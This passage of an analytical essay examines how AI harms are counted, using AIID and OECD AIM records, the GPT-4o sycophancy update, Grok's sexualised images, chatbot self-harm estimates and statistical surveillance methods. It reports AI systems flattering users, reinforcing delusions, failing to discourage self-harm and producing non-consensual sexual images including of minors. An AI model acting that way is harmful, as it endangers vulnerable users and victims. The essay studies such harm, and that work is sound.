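Counting system versions helps engineers most, but the total depends on how often a company releases them. A company that updates its model weekly has 52 versions a year in which something could go wrong, and one that updates it twice a year has two.

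### How AIID groups reports and events

A snapshot of AIID held 6,787 reports on 1,405 incidents, nearly five per incident. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, editors add later articles, lawsuits and official findings about an event to its existing record. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a regulator investigates, the regulator's notice is another report on the same incident. Heavy news coverage therefore adds reports without adding incidents, as long as editors recognise that the reports describe the same event.

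Repeated failures are harder to group. In December 2022, McGregor and colleagues introduced the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm as a known incident. The number of incidents in AIID had more than doubled that year, and they expected generative AI to make it grow much faster. They also hoped developers could use collections of similar failures as material for safety tests. AIID lists a variant under the first incident and doesn't require an outside report. A chatbot that gave a thousand people the same dangerous advice could therefore add just one to the total.

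Editors can still open a new incident if grouping would hide differences in the people, places or official responses involved. If they don't know which system was involved, the guide suggests linking the two records as related incidents instead of treating one as a variant of the other. Two identical failures might therefore count as one incident if both were known to involve ChatGPT, but as two if the chatbot was unidentified.

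A campaign can count as one incident if the same people used the same tools against the same targets for the same purpose. Editors may also record part of it separately if that part has, for example, its own well-documented victim or consequences. The guide rules out a separate record for every post, image or target.

AIID's treatment of aggregate harm has changed. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reported that AIID chose to index harms to society as incidents, even when nobody could identify a harmed individual. Its example was a record alleging that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to the users who most doubted the election. Under the 2026 guide's rule on aggregate claims, a study classified as an incident in 2024 might now be classified as an issue, which would lower the incident count even if the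 harm continued.

Even a harm with known victims can be counted as a single incident. AIID has one record for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. In AIID's total, the scandal counts the same as a football camera that followed a referee's bald head. Paeth and colleagues describe the tension between keeping one record for the whole scandal and treating each family's experience as an incident.

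Editors date an ongoing harm from its first known occurrence, so a five-year episode counts only in its first year, even if most of the victims were harmed later.

### The over-agreeable GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the updated model as overly flattering or agreeable, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28, and Fortune (2025) reported on May 1 that the company had announced a full rollback.

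The update is easy to count as a system version because it was one faulty release with known dates and a known remedy. It is much harder to count the people it harmed. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025. If the update reached that many people and one in 100,000 acted on a harmful reply, it harmed 3,000 people, few of whom would have known that an update was the cause.

The AI Incident Database's *GPT-4o* page has no incident for the update itself. One record covers several people whose delusions chatbots allegedly reinforced, including a man killed by police and others committed to psychiatric care. Four other records each cover one person. Two boys, aged 15 and 16, and a Colorado man died by suicide, and a California man attempted it. These four cases allegedly involved the same model and similar behaviour, so an editor could have grouped some of them as variants,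 but each has its own number.

At least three of those four cases are unrelated to the April update. The 16-year-old died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before its release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* dates the California man's conversations to March, and the record of the 15-year-old's death is from April 2026. The name "GPT-4o" covers several versions. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT's version of the model had received five major updates since its launch. Counting harms by model name would not show which update was responsible.

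OECD AIM also has a single entry for the California man, OECD's *ChatGPT-4o Allegedly Exacerbates Bipolar Disorder, Leading to Self-Harm* (2026). But the monitor's unit of count varies across other entries. OECD's *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Implicated in Two Tragic Deaths* (2025) covers two separate cases and three deaths. In one case a man killed his mother and himself, and in the other a teenager died by suicide. OECD's *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026) covers studies by MIT and Stanford of several companies' chatbots. An AIID editor would probably file those studies as an issue.

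### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports about 3 million images between December 29 and January 9, of which about 23,000 probably showed minors.

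That is roughly 10,000 images an hour. In an early review of Grok's public photo feed, the monitoring firm Copyleaks found about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute, or 60 an hour, a rate that Fox News described as conservative. Estimates of the same episode can therefore differ more than a hundredfold even when they use the same unit.

| One tally mark stands for | Count |
|---|---|
| An AIID incident | 1, plus a separate one for images of one woman |
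| A report attached to the main AIID incident | 29 |
| An OECD AIM entry | At least 7 |
| An image | About 3 million |
| An image that probably shows a minor | About 23,000 |
| A person in the images | Unknown |

The number of people shown can't be worked out from the number of images alone. Three million images would show 300,000 people at 10 images each, or 30,000 at 100 each. The AI Incident Database's Incident 1329 lists six harmed parties: two named women, X users, the general public, privacy and "epistemic integrity". The database also has a separate incident for the images of one of the women, whom a US immigration agent had just shot dead in Minneapolis. Its page for the other, the British politician Jess Asato, lists only Incident 1329.

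OECD AIM split the episode into at least seven entries. The first, OECD's *Grok AI Generates Sexualized Images of Minors, Prompting Global Outcry* (2026), is dated January 2, and the others are dated January 3, 5, 8, 21 and 23 and February 10. Several added new official responses, such as Indonesia's decision to block Grok, which AIID would treat as further reports on one incident. The monitor processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so it can record later coverage as a new event. But the first three entries appeared within four days of one another, so the window can't fully explain the split.

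The two collections also differ on the year, with AIID dating its incident December 25, 2025, and all seven OECD AIM entries coming from 2026. For a researcher comparing the two years, the episode would add one incident to the 2025 total in AIID, but at least seven to the 2026 total in OECD AIM.

xAI could not tell from either collection's count whether its remedies worked. The company limited some image tools in early January and, according to Futurism's timeline, added restrictions later that month on editing images of real people in revealing clothing. *The Washington Post* then found that Grok's stand-alone app could still undress people in images. A count of images by product and version would show whether the restrictions had reduced the harm or moved it from X to the app.

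### The SORT question

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* provides a template for choosing the unit before counting begins. An analyst fills in four blanks, whose initials spell SORT: "Among [subjects] that [opportunity], how many [risk events] per [time]?" The subjects are the people or things at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to the harm, and the risk event is the harm to be counted. Subjects can be people, conversations, systems or pieces of content, so the same problem can produce several valid questions. Medical researchers use a similar template, PICO, to specify the patients, intervention, comparison and outcome in a study.

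The paper's main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, compares 2024 with 2025. The subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity arises when the user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
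| Harm count for those incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | × 5,000 or more |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose by about two-thirds, but harm per conversation fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level. The paper inverts the division, printing it as 3/1.7 = 0.55, but the direction of its conclusion is correct.

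The AIID rows show the effect of mixing units within a total. A language model estimated the number of harms in each record. Both matches in 2024 were individual suicides. The 12 in 2025 were six individual cases, three safety tests and three articles about broader patterns. Almost all of the increase in the harm count came from two of those articles. One reported OpenAI's figures on users with signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other assessed chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

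The AIID figure for 2025 isn't a sound lower bound on harm, though the researchers treat it as one, because a user can show signs of suicidal thoughts and receive a good response, and such a conversation doesn't meet the study's definition of a risk event. The researchers also note that AIID's figures point in the same direction as their population estimate, but this is weak support because OpenAI's figures contributed to both.

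### What the population estimate rests on

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder calculated that, with roughly 800 million weekly users, this came to 1.2 million people a week.

Converting that weekly figure into a yearly number of people requires knowing how many of them have such conversations in more than one week. The yearly total would be 1.2 million if the same people had them every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this estimate counts messages instead of people and uses a different definition, which includes implicit signs. The company warned that small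 differences in how it measures such rare conversations can greatly change the results.

The researchers then estimated how many Americans used any chatbot each week. They combined ChatGPT's weekly users with its share of chatbot web traffic (between about 75% and 60%) and the share of its users in the United States (about 18%). This gave 34 million people in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. They applied the 0.15% to every chatbot in both years and in effect assumed that each user in that 0.15% had one relevant conversation a week.

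They used OpenAI's publications to estimate how often ChatGPT's default model gave harmful responses in these conversations. They settled on 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December. They assumed other companies' chatbots performed the same way.

The harm total is the exposure total multiplied by these failure rates. An error that affects both years equally, such as using 0.15% when the correct figure is 0.10%, therefore cancels out when one year's figure is divided by the other's. As a result, the fall in harm per conversation depends almost entirely on the assumed failure rates.

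Those rates are probably too high for ordinary use. They resemble OpenAI's results on more than 1,000 test conversations, in which the August version of GPT-5 met the company's standards 77% of the time and the October version 91%. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad responses and warned that the error rates do not represent average use. A response that falls short of OpenAI's standards also doesn't necessarily encourage self-harm or fail to discourage it. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million could therefore be far too large.

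The trend could still be right if ordinary conversations improved as much as the test ones. There is some evidence that they did between the two versions of GPT-5, where the study assumes a 60% fall in bad responses and OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real use. Evidence for the larger improvement since GPT-4o is weaker. The study assumes 87% fewer bad responses, but clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. If bad responses had fallen by only 52% from August onwards, harm per conversation in 2025 would have been about 71% of its 2024 level, and total harm would have roughly doubled.

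Comparing whole years also hides a turning point. The table shows the calculation for three weeks using the study's assumptions, with steady growth in users during 2025.

| One week in | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chatbot users | 34 million | About 165 million | 243 million |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 51,000 | 248,000 | 365,000 |
| Assumed share with a harmful response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
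| Conversations with a harmful response | 31,000 | 149,000 | 29,000 |

On these assumptions, weekly harm rose nearly fivefold and then fell below where it started. The yearly totals correctly show an increase, but a regulator who read them in January 2026 might have thought harm was still rising. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within one period.

They label the result "Mitigating", meaning that exposure is rising while harm per exposure is falling, and give that label a weight of 58.6%. "Escalating", here a rise in both, gets 9.8%, and "Unclassifiable" gets 31.6%. To calculate the weights, they treated each harm total as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure total as uncertain by a factor of 1.5, then drew random combinations of values from those ranges.

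With those settings, harm per conversation falls by more than about 5% in roughly 82% of draws and rises by more than that in roughly 14%. The method subtracts the second share from the first and treats only the difference, a little over two-thirds, as classifiable. It then divides that portion between the two labels in their original proportions, so the resulting 58.6% is not the probability that harm per conversation fell. The weights also depend on the factors of two and 1.5, which are the researchers' rough estimates. The method draws harm and exposure independently, even though one was calculated from the other.

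### People, minors and deaths

If the unit were a person, the measured improvement could be much smaller. Suppose someone has ten conversations about suicide in a year, each with the same independent chance of a harmful response. At a failure rate of 60%, that person is almost certain to receive at least one. The chance is still 98% at a failure rate of 33%, the study's average for 2025, and 57% at a rate of 8%. When the rate drops from 60% to 8%, failures per conversation fall by 87%, but the number of people in this situation who receive a harmful response falls by only 43%. In practice, failures may cluster in certain people's conversations, in which case fewer people would be affected but each would receive more harmful responses.

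Individual cases in the databases don't show an improvement either. AIID had two suicides in 2024 and six cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts in 2025. Exposure also tripled, so the rate stayed at one case per 2 million conversations. OECD AIM had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about general patterns, one person remained in 2024 and four in 2025, a rise of a third per conversation. By the study's own rules, the AIID result would be unclassifiable and the OECD AIM result would be "Escalating".

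These numbers are too small to overturn the study's conclusion. AIID's counts of two and six cases are consistent with a true rate that fell by four-fifths or one that rose tenfold. The 2025 count also includes a broader range of outcomes than the two suicides counted in 2024, and a wave of lawsuits may have brought more cases to journalists' attention.

The trend could be worse for minors than for users overall. Suppose minors account for 5% of the conversations in both years, and the chatbots they use don't improve. Harmful responses to minors would triple, from 120,000 to 360,000, while the failure rate across all users fell from 60% to about 34%. This is a realistic concern because the study applies the improvement seen in ChatGPT to every chatbot. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Such services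 are popular with teenagers, and their characters tend to agree with users. The researchers say most of the high-profile suicide cases involve teenagers, and they suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for these services.

A count of deaths would need evidence that the study doesn't have. If each harmful response carried the same small risk of death, deaths would have risen by about two-thirds between the two years, in line with total harm. But the risk is unlikely to be equal. Many people in the reported cases had confided in a chatbot over thousands of messages, and earlier models became less reliable as conversations grew longer. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. But if the remaining failures mostly affect the people in greatest danger, deaths could stay level even as harmful responses fall sharply. A full count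 would also have to subtract any deaths that chatbots prevented, which never appear in an incident database.

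## Harms that show only in aggregate

An aggregate harm gives an editor no individual case to file. If a hospital triage tool causes one extra death per thousand patients, the harm is the difference between the number of deaths that occurred and the number that would have occurred without the tool. Nobody can observe the second number, so the apparent size of the harm depends on how someone estimates it.

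### Deaths after Hurricane Maria

When the outcome is death, epidemiologists call this difference excess mortality, and it can be far larger than a count of cases. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017, and by the end of the year the government had certified 64 deaths. Its forensic institute had to confirm that the storm had caused each one. That was feasible for someone crushed by a falling wall, but much harder for a diabetic who died in November after weeks without refrigerated insulin.

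*Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households about deaths in the family. It estimated the death rate between the storm and December 31, 2017, and compared it with the rate for the same period of 2016. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) used death registrations instead. It projected the expected number of deaths between September 2017 and February 2018 from the pattern of deaths since 2010.

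| Method | Deaths due to the storm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Certified individually | 64 | – |
| Household survey, to December 2017 | 4,645 | 793 to 8,498 |
| Registrations to February 2018, assuming nobody left the island | 1,191 | 836 to 1,544 |
| Registrations to February 2018, allowing for emigration | 2,975 | 2,658 to 3,290 |

The survey's interval is very wide because it is based on only 38 deaths after the storm, but its lower end is still twelve times the certified count.

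Both estimates from registrations use the same deaths, about 16,600. They differ because roughly 8% of the population left the island after the storm, and a smaller population should have fewer deaths. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues' model put expected deaths at about 15,400 if everyone had stayed and about 13,600 after allowing for emigration. The confidence intervals around the two results don't overlap, because they allow for chance but not for a wrong baseline. In August 2018 the government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

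Nobody can list those 2,975 people. The figure is also net of any deaths the storm prevented, such as fatal crashes that didn't happen because people stayed off the roads.

An AI company can often get a better baseline than the hurricane researchers had. If it gives an update to a randomly chosen half of its users for a week, the other half show what would have happened without the update. The lender that overcharged one district has no such comparison group, so an auditor would have to argue about which borrowers elsewhere were similar enough to serve as one.

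### Drawing the boundary before looking

An apparent excess can also arise because someone chose where to look after seeing the results. CDC's guidelines define a cancer cluster as more cases than expected of the same or related cancers within a defined group, area and period. Anyone who can adjust the group, area or period afterwards can nearly always find an excess. Epidemiologists call this the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes that are closest together.

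Suppose the expected number of cases of a rare cancer over ten years is two in each of 1,000 towns, and nothing unusual is causing it anywhere. The chance that any given town has eight or more cases is about 1 in 900, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 towns does is about two in three. Residents of a town with eight cases could reasonably find that alarming.

Investigations of suspected cancer clusters seldom find a cause. *Cancer clusters in the USA* (Goodman, Naiman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 428 investigations covering 567 categories of cancer. Investigators confirmed an increase in 72 categories and linked three of those to a suspected exposure, but established a clear cause only once. Causes are hard to establish partly because cluster boundaries are drawn after the cases occur, the populations are small, and cancer develops long after exposure.

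AI data give analysts even more ways to draw a group around a chance cluster of harms after seeing the results. An analyst with records from 10 model versions, 20 countries, 6 age groups and 5 kinds of harm can make 6,000 comparisons. Even if the product harmed nobody, about 300 of them would show an apparent excess at the usual 5% level. The analyst could treat the most striking result as a suspicion and test it on the next three months of data, or list all the comparisons in advance and require stronger evidence for each one as the list grows.

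### Finding a harmed group from individual reports

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, use an advance list to look for groups that a system harms more than others. Their data are reports from people who believe that one particular system has harmed them, such as a bank's loan algorithm. The method has five steps:

1. List the groups, which may overlap, and find each group's share of the system's users.
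2. Choose a factor, β, by which a group's share of reports must exceed its share of users.
3. Set up two hypotheses for each group. Under the null hypothesis, its underlying share of reports is no more than β times its share of users. Under the alternative, it is more.
4. Each time a report arrives, update the evidence against every group's null hypothesis.
5. Flag a group once the evidence passes a threshold, which rises with the number of groups.

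Ordinary statistical tests are poorly suited to checking after every report. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm carries that risk each time someone runs it, so an administrator who runs it after each of a thousand reports will probably get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use tests that limit the risk over the whole sequence of reports, however long it lasts, and recommend one that works like a bet.

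Suppose that people over 65 make up 20% of a lender's customers and β is 1.75. The question is then whether they file more than 35% of reports. A gambler starts with $1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from someone over 65. With a suitable stake, the pot grows by 43% if it does and shrinks by 23% if it doesn't. If older customers file exactly 35% of reports, the gains and losses cancel on average, since 0.35 × 1.43 + 0.65 × 0.77 is about 1. A gambler with no advantage has at most a 1-in-100 chance of ever turning $1 into $100, so a pot of $100 is strong evidence against the null hypothesis, no matter how often the administrator has checked it.

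If the lender tracks ten groups, there are ten gamblers, and the chance that any of them reaches $100 by luck is at most 10 in 100. This is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm equally among the groups. It adds less delay than one might expect. If half of all reports really come from customers over 65, the pot grows by about 10% with every two reports. With only one group to track, the pot has to reach $10, which takes about 49 reports. With ten groups it has to reach $100, which takes about 98, and with 100 groups it has to reach $1,000, which takes about 147. In practice nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the test adjusts it after each report and may take longer.

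### From reports to harm

A flag shows that a group files more than its share of reports, which may only mean that its members complain more readily. To draw a conclusion about harm, Dai and colleagues use the report-to-harm ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. A group's relative risk, meaning its rate of harm divided by the average rate, is then:

relative risk = (share of reports ÷ share of users) ÷ (group's report-to-harm ratio ÷ average report-to-harm ratio)

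If the first bracket is at least β and the second is at most b, the relative risk is at least β/b. In the example, suppose that older customers file at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as the average customer. Their relative risk is then at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4, so they suffer the harm at least 40% more often than average. Because the average includes older customers, the difference from younger customers is larger, at least 56%. If b could be as high as 1.75, the bound falls to 1 and the flag is no evidence of extra harm.

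The same paper derives a bound on the absolute rate of harm, but it needs more information:

rate of harm ≥ (β − F) / (T − F)

T is the reporting rate of harmed group members divided by the average rate for all users, and F is the same ratio for unharmed members. In the paper's example, β is 1.5, T is 2 and F is 1, so at least half the group has suffered harm. Those values would be very unusual for a rare harm. Suppose one user in 1,000 is harmed, half of the harmed users report it, and one in 10,000 of the others reports something by mistake. If harmed and unharmed members of the group report at these same rates, T is about 833 and F about 0.17. With β still at 1.5, the minimum share of the group harmed falls to 0.16%. Someone who cannot measure T and F will therefore learn little about the absolute rate of harm.

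### Tests on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first applied the method to myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that COVID-19 vaccines occasionally cause, mostly in young men. A doctor can diagnose myocarditis in one patient but can't tell from that case alone that young men are at greater risk. The researchers ran the test on reports from the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), the US government's collection of suspected side effects, in the order they arrived. They tracked 29 groups defined by age and sex and accepted a 10% risk of at least one false alarm. Every version of the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first.

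| Test | Reports needed at β = 2 | Reports needed at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Count of reports, approximate in small samples | 34 (February 22, 2021) | 70 (March 30) |
| Betting | 61 (March 23) | 80 (April 5) |
| Count of reports, valid in any sample | 69 (March 28) | 111 (April 20) |

The figure of 34 is the least reliable, because that test's guarantee is only approximate with so few reports. The results also depended on the order in which reports arrived. When the researchers shuffled the reports 100 times, the approximate test flagged a group by the hundredth report every time, the betting test about 80 times, and the strictest test only about 20 times.

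The researchers did this analysis in retrospect, already knowing about the link to myocarditis. They searched for the word "myocarditis", which nobody would have done in February 2021 without a reason to suspect it, though they suggest that doctors' early case studies could have provided that reason. They also had to estimate how many young men had been vaccinated by multiplying the share of men by the share of people aged 18 to 29, which assumes that the ratio of men to women was the same at every age.

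The mortgage test is closer to the problem of AI harm. In 2021 *The Markup*, a news outlet, found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals that persisted after accounting for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used the same 2019 data for three large lenders and defined the harm as denying a loan to someone with a healthy debt-to-income ratio. They tracked 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. No applicant had filed a report, so the researchers simulated three patterns of reporting among rejected applicants. The table gives average results for the betting test.

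| Who reports | Reports to first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of that group | Reports to first flag, β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Everyone refused | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Mostly applicants in financial difficulty | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

On average, the first group flagged had suffered more of the defined harm, even when most reports came from people the lender had better grounds to refuse. But the β/b rule did not guarantee this result. In the simulations, some groups' report-to-harm ratios were between 1.4 and 2.7 times the average, depending on the pattern. With β at 1.2, the minimum relative risk the rule guarantees for such groups would be below 1. A real administrator would not have known the true risks, and so could not have told a flag that was correct by luck from a false one.

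The definition of harm can also produce a disparity between groups that a bank treats alike. Suppose the bank refuses 10% of the financially healthy applicants in each of two groups. If 60% of the first group's applicants and 40% of the second's are financially healthy, these refusals will affect 6% of all applicants in the first group and 4% in the second, a ratio of 1.5. To avoid this, an analyst would have to compare each group's share of reports with its share of financially healthy applicants instead of its share of all applicants.

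### Where the method fails

Reporting behaviour is usually unknown, so b is a guess. Reporting behaviour can also change suddenly. If a popular video encourages one community to complain, that community's share of reports may rise with no change in harm. Dai and colleagues note that other models are possible, but theirs treats each report as an independent draw from a stable pattern, an assumption that a coordinated campaign breaks.

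A company may also be unsure who its users are, especially where people lie about their age. Suppose it believes that 10% of its users are teenagers when the real figure is 18%. If teenagers are harmed and report at the average rate, they will file 18% of reports. That is 1.8 times their supposed share, enough for a false flag at β = 1.75.

Harm that nobody notices, such as the borrowers' extra $8 a month, produces no reports for the test to use. Even when people suspect a problem, some will decide it isn't worth the trouble to report.

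The method also misses harm that falls evenly on everyone. If an update triples the rate of bad medical advice for all users, each group's share of reports still matches its share of users. A very large group can't be flagged either. At β = 1.75, a group that makes up 60% of users would have to file 105% of the reports. An administrator who also compared the total number of reports with last month's could catch a sudden harm to everyone, but would have to allow for growth in use and for publicity.

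### Aggregated individual reporting

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider system around such tests. People affected by one AI system report their experiences, an administrator combines the reports as they arrive, and certain patterns trigger action. AIID and OECD AIM don't qualify because they collect news about all AI systems, and readers can learn little from their entries about how any one system behaves.

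The choice of what to combine makes a practical difference. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the company, which must respond. That may help the person who complained. Academics have also found patterns across the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from them. VAERS staff look for side effects that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and have discovered several this way.

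When users complained about the over-agreeable GPT-4o update in April 2025, social media brought their complaints together. The examples were funny or shocking and easy to reproduce, so they spread quickly, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Reddit users also described relatives who had developed delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but did not prompt a similarly quick response. The 2026 paper suggests that individual stories are less persuasive than evidence of a pattern, though it acknowledges that delusions are also harder to fix than a faulty update.

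No single organisation has everything it needs to run such a system. The developer knows who its users are and when it changed the model, but it can ignore or hide an unwelcome result. An outside body can publish what it finds, but it may have to guess at the number of users and often depends on short-term funding. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool falls between the two. It knows its own clinicians and can tell them when not to rely on the tool, for instance if the tool often makes mistakes about drugs taken on a schedule.

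### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than expected. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The expected number, about 33.4 million, comes from extending the growth of 2005 to 2019, and the actual number was about 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

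According to the report, the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", so there is no dismissal to record. A graduate who applies for 50 jobs and gets none cannot know whether, without AI, one of those employers would have hired two people instead of one, and the employer may not know either.

As with the deaths in Puerto Rico, the estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The shortfall is only 4.5% of the expected number of jobs, so a small change in expected growth would alter it greatly. If white-collar jobs would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, the shortfall over seven years would be about 0.8 million. If they would have grown about 0.65 points more slowly, there would be no shortfall. An ageing population or a change in the kinds of work companies need could slow growth by that much without AI.

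White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. This makes a general recession an unlikely explanation. The two other causes the researchers name, higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy hiring during the pandemic, remain possible because both could have affected office work more than other work. If April 2023 was a peak, measuring from it makes the fall look as large as possible, much as drawing a boundary around known cases exaggerates a cluster.

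Comparing industries gives better evidence about AI. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the wider economy it barely changed. This would be expected if AI were replacing junior staff, but those industries may also have hired most heavily in 2021 and 2022. The researchers caution that AI may not fully explain the missing jobs.

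*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, points to a different harm. Using data on 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, Edlich and Slok compared occupations in which people used AI heavily with the rest, before and after 2023. In the heavy-use group, they found a 6.7% decline in real wage growth and no detectable effect on employment. The two findings can both be right. If AI reduced hiring in all office jobs to a similar degree, a comparison between occupations would miss much of the effect, just as Dai and colleagues' method misses a harm that falls on every group alike. Edlich and Slok's data also end a year earlier.

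The estimate is good evidence that white-collar employment has departed from its earlier trend, but weak evidence of how much AI contributed, so it would be wrong to enter 1.5 million cases in an AI incident database. Surveillance should still cover AI's effect on hiring in some form, because there may never be a better-defined event to record.

### When an aggregate finding should be reportable

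In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve international attention. Their ten test incidents included psychological harm from chatbots, which fell below the severity threshold when they assessed each conversation separately. They escalated it only after grouping conversations with a common cause, which existing AI rules don't require. The result still depended on judgement, because their rule requires level 4 on a severity scale, and they report that the harm did not reach level 4 in any single category when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions.

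A harm that shows only in aggregate can be called a "standing condition", because it continues at a low level across a large population with no clear beginning or end. A rule that requires a report whenever such harm exists would be triggered permanently. EU rules on technology failures at financial firms use several fixed thresholds, including one of 100,000 affected clients. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That number would exceed the financial threshold every week, whether or not ChatGPT had caused any of the symptoms.

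Gomez and colleagues therefore propose monitoring against a tolerance, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and report a spike or a sustained rise above the baseline. This would work for harm caused by a faulty update. But a baseline taken from the product's past includes any harm the product has caused since its launch. The lender that has overcharged one district at a steady rate for ten years would never exceed its tolerance. A rule also needs a trigger that compares users with people who did not use the product, or whom it treated differently. Few organisations outside the developers currently have enough data to set either kind of baseline.

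Statistical significance alone would make a poor threshold for reporting, because it would make a chatbot company report a tiny rise in headaches but excuse the hospital from reporting a rise in deaths. The hospital would need about 163,000 patients before it introduced the triage tool, and as many after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 deaths per thousand. The company could detect a rise in headaches from 1% to 1.005% if it compared two groups of 100 million users.

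A better threshold would be the number of extra people harmed, set lower for graver harms and compared with the lower end of the estimate's interval. Under that rule, the household survey in Puerto Rico would have been enough to act on, since even its lower bound of 793 extra deaths is a disaster. The EU defines a "widespread infringement" by the number of countries affected, which is a poor guide to the number of people affected. The duty to report on the triage tool would have to fall on its supplier, because only the supplier could pool results from every hospital that uses it. Comparisons would have to be fixed in advance or confirmed on new data, so that companies did not report chance clusters.

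A threshold of this kind would not cover the shortfall in white-collar hiring, because no single supplier could measure it or be responsible for it. American health officials' surveillance of smoking is the better precedent. A statistics agency could publish the shortfall every quarter, with its baseline and competing explanations, and leave it out of the incident count.

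## Harms that appear late

A delayed harm can be counted in the wrong year even when its victim is easy to identify. Suppose an AI system misses a tumour on a patient's scan in 2024. The tumour begins to cause pain in 2025, a doctor finds it in 2026, and the family sues in 2027, when a newspaper first reports the case. These are the years of exposure, onset, recognition and report, and an analyst could reasonably file the case under any of them.

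### Which year a case belongs to

Atherton and McGregor tell AIID's editors to use the first of these dates that they can establish:

1. the harmful event
2. the first harm in an ongoing episode
3. the earliest identifiable event in a bounded series
4. a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation
5. the first public report of harm
6. the publication of the main source

An editor would date the misread scan to 2024 if the lawsuit gives its date, and to 2027 if no source does. AIID's incident dates therefore mix exposure, onset and report dates. Editors should explain a fallback date in their notes, but a researcher who downloads only the date column will not see the explanation.

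The choice of date can create a trend. Suppose that a product harms 100 people in each of its first four years. Fifty of them report it in the same year, 30 in the next year and 20 in the year after that. At the end of year 4, an analyst would have these reports:

| Year of exposure | Reported in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
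| 2 | – | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | – | – | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| 4 | – | – | – | 50 | 50 |
| All | 50 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 330 |

Harm seems to have halved, from 100 to 50, when counted by year of exposure, but to have doubled, from 50 to 100, when counted by year of report. The product was equally dangerous throughout. The last two exposure years look safer only because their victims have had less time to come forward.

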